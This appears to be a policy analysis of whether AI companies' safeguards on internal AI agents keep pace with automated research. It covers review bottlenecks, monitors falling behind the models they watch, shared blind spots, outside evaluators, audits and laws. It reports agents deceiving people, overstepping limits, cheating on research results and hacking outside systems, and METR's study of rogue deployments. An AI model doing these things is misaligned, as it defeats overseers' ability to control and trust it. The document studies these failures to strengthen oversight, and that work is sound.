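Control measures have one clear advantage over earned trust when a company is in a hurry, because the company can write them down and test them. If its policy requires a control evaluation before an agent may edit shared code, a manager who wants to move faster has to skip the evaluation or change the policy, and colleagues can notice either. But trust can grow without a formal decision. When OpenAI's lawyers switched to Codex within weeks, nobody had to certify that it had become reliable enough for legal work.

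The cost of control measures is easier to see than their benefit. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year running monitored models and another $1 billion monitoring them. If it halves the monitoring, it saves $500 million this year. The accidents that this makes more likely don't appear in its accounts unless they happen. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so OpenAI would keep any saving.

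A year without incidents adds to the pressure on safeguards. One manager can argue that the clean record shows the model deserves wider access, while another argues that the company can spend less on monitoring because it found nothing. A company that accepts both arguments counts the same evidence twice. Cheaper monitoring will also make next year's record less informative.

Writing a safeguard down therefore protects it better against being openly dropped than against being gradually weakened. Anthropic couldn't drop its promise to pause without making headlines, but few people outside a company would learn that it had raised an alarm threshold or shortened a review. A company that wanted its safeguards to last could also record its thresholds and review lengths, give every exemption an expiry date, and require approval for changes from someone with no stake in the next launch. OpenAI's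 commitment to publish changes within 30 days could cover such details, but only if the company wrote them into its framework and treated changes to them as material.

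## Whether oversight keeps pace with automated research

A company that never loosened a safeguard could still have weaker oversight if its research sped up while its safeguards stayed the same. More output means more alerts for the same staff to investigate. Agents that take on longer projects need wider access, so staff must decide more often whether to grant it. A model that reviews another model's work falls behind when the other one improves. Control evaluations go out of date with each new model. If an evaluation takes three weeks and the company switches models every twelve weeks, it spends a quarter of its time using a model it hasn't finished evaluating, and that share rises to half if it switches every six weeks.

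### Why review becomes the slow step

Amdahl's law, which Kapoor and Narayanan use to argue that open-ended work will hold AI research back, also explains why companies will want to cut review. Suppose that AI does 80% of a research project (*p* = 0.8) ten times faster (*s* = 10) and people do the rest at their old pace:

**speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6**

A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28. Human work still takes 20 days, so its share of the schedule has grown from a fifth to more than two thirds.

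Suppose also that people spend 10 of their 20 days on review. Before automation, skipping review would have shortened the project from 100 days to 90. Now skipping it would shorten the project from 28 days to 18, making the company's research 56% faster. A manager in a hurry would therefore save more time by dropping review than by getting a faster model, because even an infinitely fast model could not get the project below 20 days if the company kept its review.

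The example assumes the amount of work to review stays the same, but AI also increases it. Engineers at Anthropic merge eight times as much code per person as before. At that rate, someone who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 40 hours to read it all with the same care.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement, but not enough to offset the growth in code. If bugs per line and the quality of human review stayed the same, eight times as much code would lead to about 5.3 times as many bugs getting through, even if the reviewer caught a third of them. To keep the total from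 rising, bugs per line would have to fall by about 81%.

Some of that fall may happen. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, and the company expected it to be better within the year. But the test looked at bugs that engineers had introduced, so it is weaker evidence of how well Claude reviews code written by Claude. It also covered only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, and a bug that biases an experiment may never cause one.

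### How quickly tasks are getting longer

METR measures AI progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a six-month trial period, they would grow by a factor of

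**2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2**

The best public models have reached about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At this rate, the best models six months later would reach about 86 hours, or two working weeks. If a company gave each model a six-month trial, it would end the trial with good evidence about tasks roughly a third as long as those it could then delegate to a newer model.

The growth rate of time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At that rate, horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The horizons themselves are less certain, since one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

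OpenAI has seen a similar trend. In March 2026 its agents finished 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and 13% of those that would take four to eight hours. By October they finished 35% of the longer ones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In seven months the agents had become better at the longer tasks than they had been at tasks half as long.

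Research as a whole has sped up less than coding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

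Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, its researchers think they produce about four times as much, and its models improve about twice as fast. These figures use different baselines, but they shrink as Amdahl's law would predict if slower steps limited overall progress. One of those steps could be waiting for computing power to run experiments. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that Anthropic reached a twofold speedup without this becoming a bottleneck, though it still could. If it did, reviewers would have more time to catch up.

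Few people planned for this pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that had hired enough reviewers for a 1.3-fold increase in work and then saw the work double would have about a third fewer reviewers than it needed.

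Outside assessment also lags. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time METR published the review in November, time horizons had roughly doubled again, based on METR's own estimate of the doubling time.

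### When people approve what they can't assess

Human review can become a formality even when nobody decides to weaken it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, argues that this happens once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle. If agents submit 120 changes a day and staff can properly review 100, then after ten working weeks 1,000 changes are waiting and each new one faces a ten-day delay. The company has to hire reviewers, slow the agents down or let people skim, and only skimming can happen without a manager's decision.

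Academic peer review may already be under this kind of strain. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. It also cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Those papers had passed expert review, even though whether a reference exists is one of the easiest things to check.

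More time would not always help, because some work is too large or unfamiliar for anyone to follow. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The engineer could easily confirm that the errors had fallen, but checking whether any of the changes had introduced an unrelated flaw would be much more work. Another employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

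Counting how often staff step in doesn't show whether they understand the automated research they oversee. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that someone may understand the code they correct, or may send it back until the output looks right. Planting mistakes would test whether staff are paying attention, but an attentive person can also miss a mistake because they don't understand the work.

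### When the trusted model falls too far behind

A monitoring model needs time to earn trust, and the models it watches keep improving meanwhile. If the monitor is *L* months older than the worker and time horizons double every *T* months, the worker's horizon is longer by a factor of

**gap = 2^(L/T)**

The table compares the current doubling time with the earlier one of about seven months.

| Monitor's age relative to the worker | Gap when horizons double every 7 months | Gap when they double every 3.6 months |
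|---|---|---|
| 3 months older | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months older | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months older | 3.3 times | 10 times |

A company that requires a year's experience with a model before trusting it as a monitor used to face a threefold gap between the monitor and its newest model, and now faces a tenfold gap. It can narrow the gap by trusting newer models sooner, but with less evidence that they deserve trust. The gap in monitoring ability may be smaller than the one in the table, because recognizing harmful work is often easier than doing it.

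There is little direct evidence on how large a gap a monitor can tolerate. The closest is an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the researchers didn't warn the agent that this might happen. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 62%.

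Weaker models therefore seem easier to mislead, which would make them worse monitors. But these agents were choosing routes, while a monitor would be looking for misconduct and might be harder to mislead. The scout's lies were scripted, though, and a capable model that adapted its story to the monitor could be more convincing.

AI might help oversight keep pace with automated research. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored their methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't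 transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The experiment also tested whether a weak model can train a strong one well, not whether it can catch a strong one doing harm.

### When worker and reviewer share blind spots

Copies of a model often make the same choices even when they have many options. Anthropic found that when 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another experiment, the researchers asked agents each to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Agents with different histories and instructions should vary more.

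Research agents show the same tendency. Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used a single published technique. The technique may well be good, but if it had a hidden defect, nearly all the proposals would share it, and a Claude reviewer could be inclined to approve them for the same reason the agents chose it.

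Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose that every copy is blind to a share *b* of flaws and that each independently misses a share *m* of the rest. Then *k* reviewers together miss

**b + (1 − b) × mᵏ**

Suppose all reviewers miss the same 5% of flaws (*b*), and each independently misses 10% of the rest (*m*). One reviewer then misses 14.5% of flaws, two working together miss about 6%, three miss about 5.1%, and a hundred would still miss 5%.

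Groups of agents can also fail to use what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one member each favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A panel of AI reviewers could therefore approve a flawed change even if one of them had noticed the flaw. A company could reduce this risk by letting any one reviewer block a change, but it would then have more false alarms to handle.

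Testing the worker and the reviewer separately may miss problems that arise when they work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, simulated a consultancy and a software team using AI agents with different roles. The teams achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. Companies increasingly use models in teams, but much of the evidence used in permission decisions concerns one model working alone.

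### When flawed results reach later models

A mistake in AI research can spread further than one in ordinary software because it can affect how the company trains its next model, which may then help to train the one after. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood.

Whether oversight keeps pace depends on how many flaws the company fixes between models. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model would have flaws at 1.5 times its predecessor's rate if the company didn't find and remove some first. If it removes 40% of them, the rate falls by a tenth with each model. If it removes only 20%, the rate rises by a fifth each time and is about 2.5 times as high after five models. The company has to remove at least a third to keep the rate from rising.

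Faster research leaves less time to find flaws. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, they will make what used to be a year's progress in the six months a flaw might take to surface. Companies can study past defects and how much review each one received, but *Comprehension Audits* notes that such studies are lagging indicators.

So far, there is more evidence of the steps that lead to this failure than of the failure itself. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for completing tasks in unintended ways, and the company couldn't take back a training method that one of its models had published. At Anthropic, research agents sometimes cheated to improve their results, so the company had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating in about 1,600 records of their work. Without such a check, a false result could influence how the company trains its next model.

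### What AI review can cover

But AI can also speed up review. If AI took over half the review in the 28-day project and did it ten times faster, the project would take 23.5 days. Skipping that half of the review would save only another half day, so a manager would have little reason to skip it.

Review by an AI model works best where the model can point to a specific flaw that a person can quickly confirm, such as a software bug, a known security weakness or a sign of cheating in a long record. Reading 1,600 records at half an hour each would take one person about 20 working weeks, but checking the few dozen that a model flagged might take a couple of days. Checking only the flagged records wouldn't show how much the model missed, so people would also have to read a random sample of the others.

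AI is less useful for deciding what to test and whether a test is meaningful. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company would therefore still need people to design its control evaluations, even if AI could run them quickly.

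Models' judgment is improving, though. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model could give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but a company that always followed its advice would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

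### Research that is easy to check

Some results are easy to verify even if nobody could follow how the agents reached them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is nearly two million lines long, a seventh the length of an earlier 13-million-line version by Claude. People can trust that it is valid without reading all of it, as they only have to check that the theorem and its definitions, as written in Lean, mean what they should.

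This reply covers formal mathematics almost completely. It also covers much engineering with a fixed goal, such as making training code run faster without changing its results, although ordinary tests can miss errors that a proof checker would catch. It doesn't cover the agents' conduct, because a valid proof doesn't show what else they did while producing it. Anthropic therefore kept them off the internet, checked each command before it ran and had a monitor review every action.

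The research that AI speeds up most may also be the easiest to check. In a study of AI progress, Epoch AI found acceleration on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers. This is partly reassuring, because the fastest-growing work needs the least human review. But it could also widen the gap between capabilities and oversight. AI may help less with finding out whether a model hides its aims than with making it more capable, because capability researchers can often rely on clearer measures, such as speed or a benchmark score.

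### Keeping sensitive steps slow

A company can choose to work more slowly than its agents could. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends limiting the material that enters review to what reviewers can handle. *Comprehension Audits* would let work proceed only when the people responsible can show they understand what they are building. The proposed waiting periods before a new model may do capabilities research would similarly hold back a whole model, rather than particular pieces of work.

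Keeping a step at human speed suits steps that are few, easy to identify and hard to undo. Examples include changing a monitor or an agent's permissions, choosing what a successor's training will reward, adding AI-generated data to that training, and starting the largest training runs. If such steps take 5 days of a 100-day project and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, which is still almost seven times as fast as before.

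The pressure returns as AI improves. If AI did the other 95% a hundred times faster, the project would take about six days, and the slow steps would take up five of those days. A manager would then see these steps as almost the only thing holding the company back, even though they took no longer than before. Some of the slow steps would also be hard to identify in advance, since a small change to ordinary code can ruin a training run.

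These replies do little for research that depends on judgment, has no quick test, and involves hundreds of ordinary decisions. Much of the work on understanding models' aims is like this, as is deciding which small experiments to believe. The agents' method for supervising stronger models scored 97% on a small scale, and its weakness appeared only when researchers tried it on much larger models. A company could require a full-scale trial before relying on any such result, but this would use scarce computing power, and agents could produce new results faster than the company could test them.

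## Whether outsiders can check a company's safeguards

Most public information about how AI companies monitor and restrict their own models comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reports that it can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, but an outsider has no way to time it. Outsiders can't test a permission system the way customers can test a product they buy, because it works only inside the company's network.

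Testing a finished model reveals little about a company's safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a test just before release would have missed that model.

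Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify in the first place. A claim that a company monitors its agents is harder to disprove than a claim that monitoring covered 99% of agent sessions last quarter and that staff answered every serious alert within 30 minutes. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

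### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside look at internal use so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models produce before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

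METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

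The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check. They were much worse at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, though its quality varied.

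These findings support delegating in stages, since a company that found a rogue deployment could still have ended it. But much of that protection came from the agents' weaknesses rather than the companies' safeguards, and METR expected that protection to shrink within months. METR published its conclusions about two months after the assessment ended, and at the current doubling time, the length of task that models can complete grows by about half in that period.

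The Hugging Face incident loosely fits METR's distinction between starting unauthorized activity and keeping it going. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack but then easily deactivated the model responsible. The fit is only loose because the agents were taking an authorized test when they escaped.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies took part, but can't tell whether a fifth withdrew after METR found something embarrassing.

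Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it made such concessions because it needs good relationships with the companies. It rarely pushed back on redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The concessions may have been necessary to get all four to take part, but they leave the public unable to tell which company has the weakest monitoring.

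### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

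Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

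Broad redaction rights can leave readers with little to check. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This is a good reason, since helping them do so would intensify the race that puts pressure on safeguards. But it also lets a company withhold much of the evidence about the risk that most concerns outsiders.

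Even so, METR's access let it see that Anthropic was closer to a threshold than its public risk report made it sound. The August report said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of the company's research, which was defensible. But according to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

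OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

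OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of credible partners when nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. A narrow scope matters because the company helps decide what assessors examine. An assessor limited to alignment tests, for example, would have no reason to check whether anyone answers alerts overnight.

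Outside evaluators need suitable methods as well as access. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effects of the software around it. That software includes an agent's permissions.

METR's *Updates* lists three-week exercises in which outside testers found previously unknown weaknesses in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, although METR thought that models at the time of the first exercise would have struggled to exploit them. It also lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but none devoted to Google or Meta. Because this scrutiny is voluntary, companies that invite it get more public criticism than companies that disclose less.

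Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The working arrangements are similar, but METR lacks a regulator's authority. A regulator can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't end the examination. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

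### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logging, the traffic never reached the people and systems that might have noticed the problem.

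A missing filter raises no alarms, so to someone counting alerts, eleven months without a filter would look much like eleven months without dangerous requests.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

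But Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk in its February risk report. It has since raised its rating for that period from very low to low, and now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. Other companies have equal reason to worry, since any safeguard that depends on a setting can fail this way.

METR carried out its four-company assessment while the filters were off. It was studying misalignment, not biological misuse, so it had no particular reason to examine contractors' conversations. A competent, honest outside review can still miss a serious failure beyond its scope.

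Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip, so in this case a way for outsiders to report problems was more useful than a formal evaluation. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

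### What internal auditors would add

Banks and many other large companies have an internal audit function, a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work. They normally report to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Unlike a visiting evaluator, an internal auditor can see unredacted material, choose what to inspect, and come back months later to check whether anyone fixed the problems the audit found.

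In a company with permission tiers, auditors could pick 100 agents at random and compare each one's access with what its tier allows. If all 100 matched, the auditors could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 3% of agents had the wrong access. They could also check whether staff had canceled expired exemptions and whether each serious alert led to a decision.

A simple audit might have found Anthropic's missing filter. Just as accountants routinely check a company's books against its bank statements, an auditor could have compared the number of exchanges Anthropic's models handled with the number the classifiers screened. The totals would have differed by about 12 million a month on average. The auditor would not have needed to suspect the contractors' platforms, or even to know they existed.

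The company pays its internal auditors, directors who want a product launched may not welcome their findings, and the public may never hear them. Internal and outside evaluators therefore work best together, with the outsiders checking a sample of the auditors' work and reporting publicly on whether management acted on the findings.

Anthropic has tried something similar with AI. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft August risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review described the misalignment section as largely faithful but in one place more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized the complete redaction of an incident that it rated among the most informative. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but released the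 report without fully addressing them.

A review by an AI auditor is cheap enough to be worth having before every risk report. But an AI auditor is least useful for judging whether models in its own family have hidden aims, because it might share them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent of the company's management, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

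### What companies could disclose

Companies could also make outside checks easier by publishing more about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards around them and who governs their use. Several of their questions directly concern permission tiers.

| Question | What an answer would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| How long do agents usually work without a person steering them? | How quickly the company is widening delegation |
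| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | How much depends on review by other models |
| Which uses of internal models does the company prohibit? | Which limits apply at every tier |
| Has the company tested whether a model could fool its monitors? | How much evidence supports its claims about detection |
| What will the company do if it observes concerning behavior? | Whether it has decided in advance when to reduce a model's access |

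Answers could also do harm by revealing a company's research methods or helping a misaligned model avoid the safeguards. News that one company had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research could push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. After a short delay, companies could publish some of those details, such as how an internal model is related to public ones.

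One proposal, intended to limit the reporting burden, is for companies to report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The length of task that the best models can complete is currently growing by about 80% every 90 days, so less frequent reports would quickly go out of date.

A company can report only what it believes about its safeguards, so even better questions won't reveal failures it doesn't know about. If someone had asked Anthropic in February whether its biological filters covered all its contractors' conversations, it might have said yes in good faith.

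### What laws and commitments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use most directly. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries of these assessments. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

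SB 53 does not cover a lot of internal AI use. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Agents that ruin experiments or quietly weaken a monitor would not obviously meet that threshold. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and better training methods can produce a very capable model with fewer.

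New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 excluded use reasonably necessary for developing a model from its definition of deployment, which could have exempted much of the work that AI companies delegate to AI. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

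The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to describe how they use a model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployments.

Lawyers disagree about what the AI Act covers. It mainly applies to models that a company puts on the market or into service, and it exempts research and testing before that point. Its preamble suggests that the rules may not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for other people. An agent that helps build the company's next product might or might not be covered. Kwon and Casper identified this kind of unclear scope as a gap in both American and European rules.

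A case may soon test the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly in December, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers the tests in which the hacks occurred, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, a company could have more obligations to the Commission for a mediocre chatbot on sale in Europe than for a much stronger model that runs its research.

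The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until then, it is unclear how much access an auditor must have. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot plausibly satisfies the accord even though it falls short of Altman's promise.

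### Who could lower a model's permissions

| Arrangement | Company's control over what the public learns | Power to lower a model's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company assessment | Could redact, or leave silently | None |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Can redact within set categories, but has no veto | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Can redact and request delays | None |
| Internal audit | Decides what to publish | Through the board |
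| SB 53 | Can redact trade secrets and security details | Indirect, by enforcing the company's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Gives the Commission details that the public may not see | Indirect, through fines and limits on sales |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | None |

Evaluators can only report, and a company can publish their criticism and continue as before. METR's review of the February risk report led Anthropic to correct how it had counted a survey answer, but there is no public sign that the review changed what any model could do. Reports can still have an effect if customers, employees or lawmakers respond, but their responses usually take longer than an agent needs to do damage.

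A board acting on an internal audit could reduce a specific model's access the same day. No other body in the table could act that fast, but the board's members are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

SB 53 could indirectly give permission tiers legal force, because a company that wrote its tiers into its published framework and then ignored them would be breaking the law. But the state can enforce only what companies wrote, which rewards them for keeping their frameworks vague. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, compared with the extra $2 billion a year that loosening safeguards earned in the earlier example of two competing companies.

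The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Even if a company were certain to receive the maximum fine, the fine would outweigh a $2 billion gain only if the company's annual revenue were more than about $67 billion. Sales restrictions don't directly affect a model that the company never sells.

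The law Amodei proposed in November would let the government block an internal deployment, which none of these arrangements clearly allows. An agency would first have to learn that the deployment existed and that its safeguards were inadequate. Evaluators already working inside the company would be well placed to inform the agency, provided the company could not redact what they said.
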